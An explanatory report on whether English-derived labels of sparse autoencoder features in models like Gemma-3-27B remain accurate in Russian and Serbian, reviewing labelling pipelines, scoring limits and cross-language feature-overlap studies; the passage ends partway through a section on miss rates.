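# Whether English-derived labels of sparse autoencoder features hold in other languages

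## Sparse autoencoder features and how they get their labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. The raw activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, but many features track something a person can name, such as a topic, a grammatical form or a punctuation mark. A dictionary holds thousands or millions of features, too many for people to read through, so a second language model usually reads passages on which each feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the feature, called its label.

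Researchers and auditors rely on the labels to understand a model, monitor it or change its behaviour. Most of the passages the labels are based on are in English, but the models handle many languages. The usual way of making and checking labels doesn't show whether a label still holds when the same content is in Russian, Serbian or Chinese.

### Activation vectors and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (Google's Gemma-3-27B has 62), each of which adds something to it. The vector at a token's position after a given layer is called an activation vector. The layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the last token of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence.

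Early work on interpreting neural networks studied individual units, called neurons, by looking for the inputs on which each was most active. Many neurons responded to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, which *NeuronScope* (2026) still describes as widespread in large language models. In the best-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions (Liu and Deng, 2026, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*). Each concept then corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space, which is a particular combination of many neurons, and these directions overlap.

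Several recent studies dispute how bad the overlap is. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. If these results hold up, SAEs lose part of their original rationale. Labels would still be a problem, because automatic descriptions of neurons also come from the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" to a model's answers about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel, but its automatic description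 does not mention John.

### What it means for a feature to fire

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector z with one entry per feature, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂. In Liu and Deng's notation:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one column per feature. Multiplying x by that column measures how far x points in the feature's direction, and b_enc shifts the result up or down. Then σ sets most entries to zero. W_dec has one row per feature, and each row is a direction in the model's activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, plus the constant b_dec. Training adjusts the matrices and biases so that x̂ is close to x while few entries of z are nonzero. Training doesn't specify which concepts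 the features should represent, so they have no labels when it ends.

The SAEs most relevant to this report belong to Gemma Scope, a series of open releases for Google's Gemma models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million features, with targets for how many should be active at once. The lowest target is 10 to 20, or roughly one in a thousand features in a dictionary of 16,384.

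These SAEs use a function called JumpReLU for σ. The original SAE design, according to Google DeepMind (2024), struggled to detect which features are present and to estimate their strength at the same time. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θᵢ. If aᵢ is the feature's entry in xW_enc + b_enc, then

zᵢ = aᵢ when aᵢ > θᵢ, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise.

A feature fires on an input when zᵢ is above zero. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured firing at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B. The median threshold was 339, about 22 features fired at the last token of a text, and the median firing feature was at 1.67 times its threshold. Only 11.6% of firing features were within 10% of their thresholds, so firing is rarely due to numerical noise. However, any value below a feature's threshold becomes zero. If the threshold is 339, an input that takes the feature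 to 330 gives the same zero as an unrelated input.

### How a model writes and scores a label

In auto-interpretation, a language model writes the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large text collection, through the model under study and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens and gave them to another model, Llama 3.1 70b Instruct. They put the tokens where the feature fired between double angle brackets, listed the activation strengths after each passage, and asked Llama for a concise description of what the passages had in common. Labelling a million features this way cost about $200.

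An example from EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, shows why the method often works. One feature's highlighted phrases include "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so an English reader would call it a feature for idioms.

A feature's label depends on which passages are used to write it. Many pipelines use only the top-activating examples, the passages on which the feature is strongest. Paulo and colleagues found that these give short, specific labels that fit strong activations better than weak ones. Passages drawn from the whole range of strengths gave labels that covered more of a feature's behaviour but were sometimes too vague to mean much.

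The next step is to score the label. In the older method, simulation, a model reads the label and predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths. Detection takes less compute. The scoring model receives the label and a set of whole passages, and marks whether the feature fires on each passage. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a prompt that describes the scorer as a linguistics researcher, gives "male pronouns" as a sample label, and specifies a list of ones and zeros as the output. Fuzzing works on single tokens. The scorer receives passages with the right or wrong tokens marked, and has to identify which passages are marked correctly. A label that names the right word but ignores its context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

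Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, a public implementation of fuzzing, uses 100 passages on which the feature fires, ten from each of ten bands of firing strength, and 100 on which it does not. The score is the average of the scorer's accuracy on the two sets. If the scorer is right on 90 of the firing passages and 80 of the non-firing ones, the score is 0.85. Guessing gives about 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with people's ratings of how well 81 labels fitted their passages, and found a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the pipeline.

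### The text behind the Gemma Scope labels

Most people meet these labels on Neuronpedia, a public website created by the engineer Johnny Lin, where users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors. By January 2026 it had pages for over 64 million features of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, according to Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, though some labels were still on the way. Each page names the text sample from which the site drew its example passages. The samples for three of the dictionaries are these:

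| Dictionary | Text sample | Passages | Tokens per passage | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma-2-2B | the Pile, without copyrighted parts | 36,864 | 128 | 4.7 million |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma-3-27B, base model | the Pile, without copyrighted parts | 392,802 | 256 | 100.6 million |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma-3-27B, chat model | "lmsys + oasst1" | 238,145 | 512 | 121.9 million |

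The Pile is a large, mainly English collection of text. The last row lists two collections of chatbot conversations, which include other languages besides English, but Neuronpedia does not list the share of each language. The labels for Gemma 3's base and chat models are therefore based on quite different text, and a finding about one set of labels may not hold for the other.

The same feature can get very different labels. On Neuronpedia, feature 1 at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, from the first dictionary, is labeled "numeric values and references to measurements or levels" by GPT-4o-mini and "asterisk marks" by GPT-4.1-mini. Neither label has a score. The two models received different prompts. The older prompt, Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, adapts a method OpenAI built for neurons in 2023 and lists tokens with their activation strengths. The newer one adds the output tokens that the feature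 makes most likely, and for this feature nine of the top ten contain an asterisk.

Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, explains why the labelling prompt changed. Some features have more to do with the next word than with the current one, and a labelling model given only the current word misses the pattern. The old prompt produced the label "citation numbers" for one feature. The new prompt, which also lists the tokens that follow the feature's peak activation, produced "say 8". Lin also says that auto-interpretation often fails to label a feature accurately.

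For Gemma Scope 2, the labelling model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gets even less context. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* settings specify 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token itself and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes. The same page lists recent labels for the Gemma 3 chat model, and some of the passages beside them are not in English. "Comport behavior" appears next to a French sentence about computers that behave like humans, and "through" next to a Chinese sentence. The labelling model therefore does receive text in other languages, at least for the chat model. The output tokens can also include other languages. On Neuronpedia, a feature labelled "documentation links and related topics" promotes both "Concepts" and its Chinese equivalent. This is evidence about the feature's effect on the model's output, but a feature can promote a Chinese word without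 ever firing on Chinese text.

### Why English takes over

Suppose a feature fires equally often and equally strongly in every language, so its top examples are a random draw from the sample. If a share p of the sample is Russian, the probability that none of the feature's top n examples is Russian is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 examples, that probability is about 67% if 2% of the sample is Russian, and about 96% if 0.2% is.

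The shares are illustrative, and real passages are not fully independent draws, since web text contains many near-copies. Karne cites figures for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English is the main language of 40 to 45% of its pages, Russian of 6 to 7%, and Serbian of 0.2 to 0.27%. If 6.5% of passages were Russian, a set of 20 examples would contain no Russian about a quarter of the time. At Serbian's share, a set would contain no Serbian about 95% of the time.

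A single Russian passage among the 20 would probably not change a label, and at a 2% share the chance of two or more is only 6%. For a language with a 0.2% share, a pipeline would have to show the labelling model about 1,500 examples per feature to have a 95% chance of including even one passage. Enlarging the text sample from 4.7 million tokens to 100 million does not help, because the amounts of Russian and English both grow about twentyfold and the expected mix of languages in the top 20 stays the same. The odds change only if the mix of languages in the sample changes, as when researchers write labels from multilingual text.

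It is also generous to assume that a feature fires equally on Russian and English text. The feature with the asterisk label fires on 0.024% of tokens, or about 1,100 tokens in its sample, so its top 20 examples are roughly the strongest 2% of its activations. If Russian text activates a feature even slightly less strongly than English text does, Russian passages may never appear among its top examples.

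Now take a feature that fires only in English. Its top examples are English passages about the same subject, and its label will read much like that of the feature that works everywhere. Somebody who has only the two labels can't tell the two features apart. (Features specific to some other language are a different matter, because their top examples are all in that language and the labelling model can mention it.)

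### Why the score does not catch the problem

Scoring is meant to find labels that fail, but it can miss failures in other languages because the test passages usually come from the same sample as the examples. Suppose a feature labeled "volcanoes" fires on English passages about volcanoes and never on Russian ones. A detection test with 100 firing and 100 non-firing passages, the numbers Paulo and colleagues use, can reveal this failure only if the non-firing passages include a Russian one about volcanoes. The scorer would then wrongly predict that the feature fires on it. If 2% of the sample is Russian and one passage in a thousand is about volcanoes, the expected number of such passages is 100 × 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.002. About one test in 500 would include one, and the wrong answer would lower the average of the two rates by 0.005.

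A feature that fires in Russian for an unrelated reason is only a little easier to detect. If it fires at the same rate across languages, about two of the 100 passages it fires on would be Russian. If the scorer gets both wrong, the score falls by 0.01.

Paulo and colleagues found a similar problem with activation strength. Labels made from top examples were less accurate on passages where the feature activated weakly, and a test on only the strongest passages would have hidden this. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, reports that crowdsourced human evaluations also typically assess only the highest-activating inputs, with unreliable results. The remedy in both cases is to test labels on inputs that the labelling step left out. Karne notes that earlier evaluations did not do this for language and stayed within one language. Neuronpedia's auto-interpretation score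 of 0.83 for the whole dictionary *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* therefore measures how well labels fit the kind of text in its sample of two million tokens, and it would be about the same even if none of the features activated on Serbian text.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much a label can depend on the text used to derive it, even within English. They studied BERT, a 2018 language model whose activation vectors have 768 numbers. For each of 624,712 sentences, they computed the final-layer vector that BERT produces for the sentence as a whole. The sentences came from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For a given neuron, they then looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

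The top sentences for neuron 221 had a clear pattern in each of three datasets, but knowing one pattern would not have helped a reader predict the others. On the Quora questions, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would have been a reasonable label. On one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with dates and reported events, such as a plan for a football stadium or a day in the Battle of Britain. In the novels, they described characters who pull something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

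Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or random picks. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, against 14% of the random sets. Across the four sources, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions in the activation space showed patterns about as often as neurons, in 82% of sets. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents that theme, since an arbitrary direction will usually show one too.

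Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. The four sources occupy separate regions of the space, and a simple classifier could tell most of them apart. Within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a subject that depends on the region. Annotators' readiness to see patterns also contributed. The researchers advise checking an interpretation on several datasets before believing it.

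The study doesn't prove that SAE labels fail across languages in the same way, though it is a short step from datasets to languages. It tested neurons and random directions in a small, older model, and its datasets are essentially English, although annotators labeled a few sets from the novels simply "Spanish" or "Non-English". In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the labels of SAE features also scored well above those of neurons. The study's warning about method still applies. If Russian text occupies a different region of the activation space from English text, ten or twenty English passages can't guarantee what the same feature responds to in Russian, however consistent they look.

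### What a label promises in another language

Someone who reads the label "volcanoes" and applies it to Russian text may be counting on three different things.

The most basic requirement for an English-derived label to hold in another language is that the feature fires on the same content. If it fires on an English sentence about an eruption, it should fire on the Russian translation. Anyone who uses the feature to detect that content depends on this. Researchers can check it with parallel text, which has the same sentences in several languages. Karne did this for Russian and Serbian and counted how often features did not fire.

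A feature that fires on every Russian sentence about volcanoes could also fire on Russian recipes, even though a reader may assume from its label that it fires only on text about volcanoes. Testing the feature on translated volcano sentences would not reveal this. To find out, one has to run the feature on Russian text that was not selected by topic, collect the passages on which it fires and check whether the label describes them.

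Finally, the label may serve as a guide to how the feature affects the model's output. This doesn't follow from the other two promises, even in English. Liu and Deng stress that labels based on activating text are correlational. They describe the contexts in which a feature activates, but not what would change without it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9b that makes the model produce words about reputation, although its inputs have no simple description. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly more interpretable effects on output than features with high scores.

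Ablation directly tests a feature's effect on the model's output by setting zᵢ to zero while the model runs and leaving everything else in place. In the formulas above, this subtracts the feature's strength times its decoder row from the activation vector. Liu and Deng ablated features whose decoder rows pointed to a coherent group of output tokens, 100 per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each one with a feature from the same layer that fired at the same position but whose decoder row pointed to no such group. Removing the coherent feature changed the score of its main token more in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The effects were often large, but Liu and Deng ran each ablation only on the prompt that activated the feature most, so a claim about the feature's effect in Russian would need the same intervention on Russian text.

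## How many features a sentence shares with its translation

Some SAE features clearly respond to the same thing in several languages. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found early examples in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest SAE, one feature fires most strongly on English mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several other languages, including Russian, Greek, Korean and Vietnamese, and deleted any English in parentheses. In every example they show, this feature fired more strongly on average than any other. Another feature fires on the word "bridge" in several languages, and a third fires on that word in the names of particular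 bridges, such as the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke".

These examples include only a handful of sentences per feature, too few to show how often a feature carries over to other languages. Templeton and colleagues did measure specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. They had another model grade about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and nearly all the strong activations fit the description. They had more trouble with sensitivity, which is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. Measuring it requires text about the concept that nobody has picked with the feature in mind, and such text is hard to produce. They left the problem to future work.

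Whether a feature carries over to another language depends mostly on its sensitivity. Parallel text avoids part of the difficulty of measuring sensitivity, because the translators knew nothing about the feature.

### 300 sentences in four versions

Karne built a test of this kind from FLORES+, a benchmark of sentences that professionals have translated into many languages. The test uses 300 sentences, about 100 each from Wikinews, Wikijunior (children's books) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide). Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic script and Serbian in Latin script.

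Serbian is useful here because people write it in both alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything. The two versions have the same words in the same order, so any difference between their features must come from the characters. Verma and colleagues (2026), whom Karne cites, found that a language normally written in another script activates a largely separate set of features when it appears in Latin letters. The unfamiliar spelling could have caused this, since most of those languages rarely appear in Latin letters in training data, whereas both written forms of Serbian are in ordinary use.

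Every version also comes in three conditions: the original, a paraphrase and a random partner. The original is the FLORES+ sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases, with instructions to keep names and numbers unchanged and not to turn "some" into "most", and then translated them into Russian and Serbian. Karne kept only candidates that scored at least 0.80 for similarity on LaBSE, a model that compares the meanings of sentences across languages. The random partner is an unrelated FLORES+ sentence in the same language and script whose length differs by at most three words. The 300 sentences, each in four versions and three conditions, make 3,600 texts.

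Two native speakers of each language checked the paraphrases. Each judged 200 pairs, 100 of which the other speaker also judged, and corrected any paraphrase that changed the meaning or read unnaturally. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 90.7% of the Russian ones and 70.7% of the Serbian ones, and a typical correction changed one to three words. About a quarter of the Serbian paraphrases had changed the meaning before correction. This doesn't affect the main overlap results because, for Serbian, those comparisons use only the original sentences.

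### Measuring the overlap

Karne ran each text through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which features fired at the last token, separately for each layer. The dictionaries had 16,384 features per layer. This gives one active set for each text and layer. To compare two active sets A and B, Karne used the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Identical sets score 1, and sets with no features in common score 0. The score does not weight features by strength, so a feature that barely passes its threshold in Russian counts as much as one far above it.

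Jaccard values look lower than most people expect. If both sets have n features and share k of them, the union has 2n − k features, so J = k / (2n − k), and k = 2nJ / (1 + J). For sets of 22 features, the average at layer 31, a Jaccard index of 0.50 means about 15 shared features, or two thirds of each set. The last column of this table gives Karne's averages converted in the same way.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard index | Features in common, out of 22 |
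|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | about 19 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | about 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | about 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | about 12 |
| All of these and the meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | about 5 |

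The conversion is rough, because the Jaccard values are averages over all layers and the 22 comes from one layer.

The last two rows matter most for labels. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it share about 12 of their 22 features, even though their script and wording differ. An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one share about 5. Those five presumably have little to do with the subject of either sentence. Both texts are short, edited prose, and Karne records the model's features at the end of each, so features for the end of a sentence would fire on both. That leaves about seven shared features that depend on what the sentence is about.

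Some of the seven may reflect the kind of text more than its exact content. Karne matched the random partners on language, script and length, but the partners don't exactly follow the original split between news, children's books and travel guides, so a news report could have a travel tip as its partner. A feature for news reports would then fire on the English report and its Russian paraphrase, but not on the travel tip. A stricter baseline would pair each news report with a different news report.

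An English paraphrase loses about 5 of the 22 features, more than a change of alphabet does in Serbian. This is probably partly because the features are read only at the last token, and a reworded sentence often ends on a different word. Translation changes word order too, so some of the features that disappear between English and Russian might disappear in any rewording. The four comparisons don't include an English original with its direct Russian translation, which would show how much of the drop to 0.39 comes from the new wording. The figure of 0.50 for a change of language comes from Russian and Serbian, which are both Slavic, and a pair such as English and Chinese could well share fewer features.

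The averages hide large differences between layers. The overlap between English and the Russian paraphrase drops in the first layer or two, peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines. At the peak, about 16 of 22 features would be the same. The overlap between Serbian and Russian is high in the early layers and falls through the second half of the network, while the overlap between the two Serbian scripts stays high until a sharp drop near the output. Karne links the late declines to earlier findings that the last layers specialise in producing the next word, which has to be in a particular language and script. But the baselines for script and language stay roughly flat in those layers, and Karne offers the explanation only tentatively.

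### Other models and dictionaries

Karne repeated the measurements with several other setups. With SAEs in which more features fire per text, the comparisons came out in the same order and the curves across layers were the same. This was also true of a dictionary sixteen times as large, with about 262,000 features, although all the overlaps were somewhat lower. Karne attributes the lower overlaps to sparser firing in the larger dictionary. Feature splitting may also contribute. Templeton and colleagues found that a "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. When one broad feature splits into eleven narrow ones, a sentence and its translation have more chances to activate different ones.

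The smaller Gemma models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, also had more overlap across scripts than across languages, and far more between texts with the same meaning than between unrelated ones. The curves for the smallest model were noisier.

Llama-3.1-8B is a stronger test because it comes from a different company and Karne used SAEs that another group had trained by a different method. The overlaps were lower throughout. The two Serbian scripts again had the highest overlap, but it averaged 0.48, compared with 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B. The overlap for meaning again peaked in the middle layers, well above its baseline. The general pattern therefore isn't specific to Gemma, though the exact numbers vary with the model and the SAE.

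The overlap values also depend on which tokens are used. Karne tried two ways of combining all the tokens instead of using only the last one. With mean pooling, which averages over the tokens, the order of the four comparisons stayed the same, but the values varied erratically between layers. With max pooling, which takes each feature's highest value, the overlap was close to 1. Neither method cleanly separated related sentences from unrelated ones, so Karne kept the last token. This is reasonable for detecting a difference, but it misses features that are active only earlier in the sentence. For example, a feature that fires on the word "volcano" in the middle of a sentence and is inactive by the end is not counted in any language.

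### A count of the whole dictionary

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to identify language-specific features. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* extends this to a full count of how many features in a dictionary belong to all languages and how many to only one. It studies Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for more than 70 languages. The team trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 28 of the model's 36, using a balanced collection of text in 61 languages, and then ran it on about 1,000 parallel sentences in each language from FLORES-200, a forerunner of FLORES+.

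They classified a feature as language-specific if at least 60% of its firing was in one language, script-specific if at least 50% was in one script, and universal if its firing was spread widely across scripts. In the main version of Tiny Aya, 12,504 features (about 76%) were universal, 975 (6%) were script-specific and 226 (1.4%) were language-specific. The remaining 2,640 fitted none of these categories. The proportions were almost the same in three regional versions of the model.

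The team first had to correct the raw counts, because the number of features that fire on a token varies widely between languages. It was about 645 for Irish, 398 for Welsh, 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. The team doesn't know why, and differences in tokenization explain little of the overall pattern. Before the correction, 752 of the 941 language-specific features were Irish.

In a simplified case with two languages, if a feature fires 645 times on an Irish text and 90 times on its Gujarati translation, about 88% of its firing is in Irish, so it passes the 60% test. But Irish activates every kind of feature about seven times as often as Gujarati, so the feature is equally common in both languages relative to their total firing. Cohere Labs corrected for this by scaling each language's firing to the same total before calculating the shares. This reduced the number of features counted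 as language-specific from 941 to 226. Irish still accounted for 93 of them, and 40 of the 61 languages had one or none.

The same imbalance would distort a Jaccard index. If 645 features fire on an Irish token and 90 on a Gujarati one, the index can't exceed 90/645, or 0.14, even if all 90 also fire on the Irish token. That is about the value Karne found for unrelated sentences. A low overlap can therefore mean only that one language activates more features.

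Cohere Labs is more confident that most features are universal than it is in the figure of 76%. The team trained the SAE to use 64 features per token, but the released version has looser thresholds, so about 140 fire on average. Some of the extra firings are weak and spread over many languages, which pushes features into the universal group. The team also used only one layer and did not test other values for the 60% and 50% cut-offs.

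A more basic limit is that "universal" describes how widely a feature fires and doesn't require it to fire on the same content.

### Sharing in the middle layers

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, also measured how widely features fire. A cross-layer transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary as an SAE, but it predicts what the MLP, one type of component, adds to the model's activity at the same layer and at later ones.

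The researchers trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. For each feature, they counted the short sequences in each language on which it fired and turned the counts into shares p₁ to p₅. They then computed the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

A feature's entropy ranges from 0, if it fires in only one language, to about 1.61 (using natural logarithms), if it fires equally in all five. In the 12-layer models, average entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. Llama-3.2-1B had a similar curve, but a model with only four layers did not. The curve also appeared in a model that the researchers trained without any English, so the shared features in the middle don't depend on English being the main language. The overlap Karne measured between English and Russian peaked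 in a similar place, the lower-middle layers. This is one of the firmer findings in the area because it appeared with two methods and in several models.

Harrasse and colleagues also give percentages for overlap, which are harder to use. They looked at features that fire on at least 3% of tokens and assigned a feature to a language if at least half of the sequences on which it fired were in that language. They report that the features of other languages overlapped with those of English by about 77% in the model trained on 20% English and 84% in the model trained on 90% English. In the 20% English model, the features of the other languages overlapped with one another by about 89% on average.

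These numbers don't follow from the definition. Each sequence is in one language, so a feature can belong to both French and English only if exactly half of its sequences are French and the other half English. That should almost never happen, so the overlap should be close to zero. The actual calculation must have differed from the printed one. Until somebody explains how, the entropy curves are the better evidence from this study.

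### 90% in Gemma and 5% in Llama

The highest figure for sharing comes from Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. They had five models solve grade-school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages. They trained their own SAEs, some with an added objective that rewards sharing across languages. The figures here are for the SAEs trained without this objective, in which up to 128 features fire at each token. To compare two languages, Bogdanov and Huang lined up the solutions from the end and counted how many of the 128 features fired in both.

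In Gemma-3-4B, a sentence and its translation shared 87 to 96% of their active features, depending on the layer. In two Qwen models, the overlap ranged from 11 to 62% and was higher in deeper layers. It was 1 to 17% in Phi-3-mini and only 4 to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B, which is five to eight features out of 128.

This does not necessarily mean that English labels are nearly safe in Gemma and nearly useless in Llama, because Bogdanov and Huang note in an appendix that Gemma has about 90% of its features in common "regardless of problem". If an English solution about apples shares as many features with a Chinese solution about train tickets as with a Chinese one about apples, the overlap is no evidence that features for apples carry over between the languages. Karne found that related texts share more features than unrelated ones, but here that gap nearly vanishes.

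Part of the reason may be that the researchers trained the SAEs on normalised activation vectors, in which every coordinate has a similar range, but counted the shared features on vectors without this normalisation. If a few coordinates are very large in every text, they could push the same features into the top 128 each time. This is a guess. Bogdanov and Huang repeated part of the experiment with normalised vectors, but the results did not settle the question. The numbers of shared features changed, and the run produced no valid result for Gemma.

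The texts also differed from Karne's. A model that solves a problem separately in German and in Chinese can take different steps and use different numbers of words, so the two solutions are not translations of each other. This may partly explain the low sharing in Llama, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's solutions weren't translations of each other either. The features that were shared most consistently fired on things like the full stop after the final answer, or the verb in "the answer is" and its equivalents in German and Spanish. These are real similarities between languages, but they are little evidence about labels for subjects such as volcanoes or disease.

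### Why the percentages don't compare

The four results look as if they answer the same question, but they count different things.

| Study | Result | What it counts | How it treats content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karne | Jaccard index of 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated text | Features active at the end of two texts | Same meaning, with an unrelated baseline |
| Cohere Labs | About 76% universal | All features in a dictionary, by how widely they fire | Not compared sentence by sentence |
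| Harrasse and colleagues | 77 to 89% overlap | Frequent features assigned to two languages | Not compared sentence by sentence |
| Bogdanov and Huang | 87 to 96% in Gemma, 4 to 6% in Llama | Features active in two solutions | Same problem, but Gemma's figure is about as high for different ones |

Some of the differences arise only because the results use different measures. If two sets of equal size have 90% of their features in common, their Jaccard index is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. Karne's Jaccard index of 0.39 likewise corresponds to about 56% of each set, and the 0.13 for unrelated text to about 23%. The two Gemma results are then 56% and roughly 90%, which is still a wide gap. Model size is unlikely to explain the gap, because Karne found similar patterns in Gemma models both smaller and larger than the one Bogdanov and Huang used.

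The census of Tiny Aya can't be converted into the share of features a sentence has in common with its translation, because it counts every feature in the dictionary once, however rarely it fires. Comparisons of active sets give more weight to features that fire often. If 95% of a dictionary's features were specific to one language but rare, and the other 5% fired on nearly every token in every language, a census would classify the dictionary as almost entirely language-specific, yet translations would share most of their active features. Conversely, if every feature fired equally often in all languages but on unrelated sentences, the census would count 100% of features as universal, yet a sentence would share no more features with its translation than with any other text.

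Karne's comparison is the most informative of the four about whether labels hold in other languages, because it keeps the meaning fixed and shows how many features unrelated text would share. It supports the view that some features respond to content across languages, at least between English and Russian.

### From sets of features to single labels

Even a high overlap wouldn't show that a particular label holds in another language. An overlap of 12 out of 22 is an average over many features, and the 12 can include features for punctuation or news style as well as for the topic. Someone who wants to use the "volcanoes" feature on Russian text needs to know whether it is one of the 12 shared features.

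The average overlap would barely change if the label failed in Russian. Suppose the feature fires on three of the 300 English sentences and on their Russian paraphrases. If it never fired in Russian, the label would be useless in that language, but the number of shared features in each of the three pairs would fall only from about 12 to 11, and the union would stay at about 32. The Jaccard index for these pairs would fall by about 0.03, and the average over all 300 pairs would fall by 0.0003, which leaves it at 0.39.

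A feature can also be shared across languages and have the wrong label. In the Tiny Aya project, a Cohere model labeled each feature using the multilingual sentences that activated it most strongly, but many of the labels did not fit. One label described Japanese politeness, but the feature's strongest activation was on a Tamil token. The team hand-checked the labels it presented as reliable and treated the rest as a starting point. Counting how many languages a feature fires in would not have revealed the mistake, because the count doesn't use the label.

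The Golden Gate Bridge example has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It shows how one feature with a known label behaves in other languages, but only on a few sentences about one famous object. Testing labels in general requires checking many labeled features on many translated sentences and counting how often each feature fails to fire, which Karne did next.

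## How often labelled features miss the same content in another language

To test labels one at a time, Karne took features that fire on a sentence in both English and Russian, kept those whose labels describe a topic or meaning, and checked whether they also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. The test used the same 300 sentences and model (Gemma-3-27B) as the overlap comparison, and also read the features at the last token. Depending on the layer, the features did not fire on 21 to 30% of the Serbian sentences and 7 to 15% of English paraphrases.

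### How a feature enters the test

The test pool contains every pair of a feature and a sentence where the feature fires on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The texts differ in script, language and wording, so Karne treats firing on both as strong evidence that the feature responds to the meaning. But a feature for the end of a sentence would also fire on both, so there is a further check on the labels.

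Neuronpedia had labels for four of the model's 62 layers: 16, 31, 40 and 53. The main results use labels written by Claude Sonnet, and a second set of results uses labels written by Gemini Flash Lite, Neuronpedia's default. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified each label as describing either content or a surface property, such as punctuation or a particular language. Karne discarded the features with surface labels.

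At layer 16, this check kept 287 of 437 features but only 1,072 of 4,777 pairs. The discarded features averaged about 25 pairs each and the kept features fewer than four, so the check mostly removed features that fire on many different sentences.

The miss rate for a version c of the sentences, such as Serbian in Cyrillic letters, is

miss rate(c) = (pairs in the pool whose feature does not fire on version c) / (all pairs in the pool)

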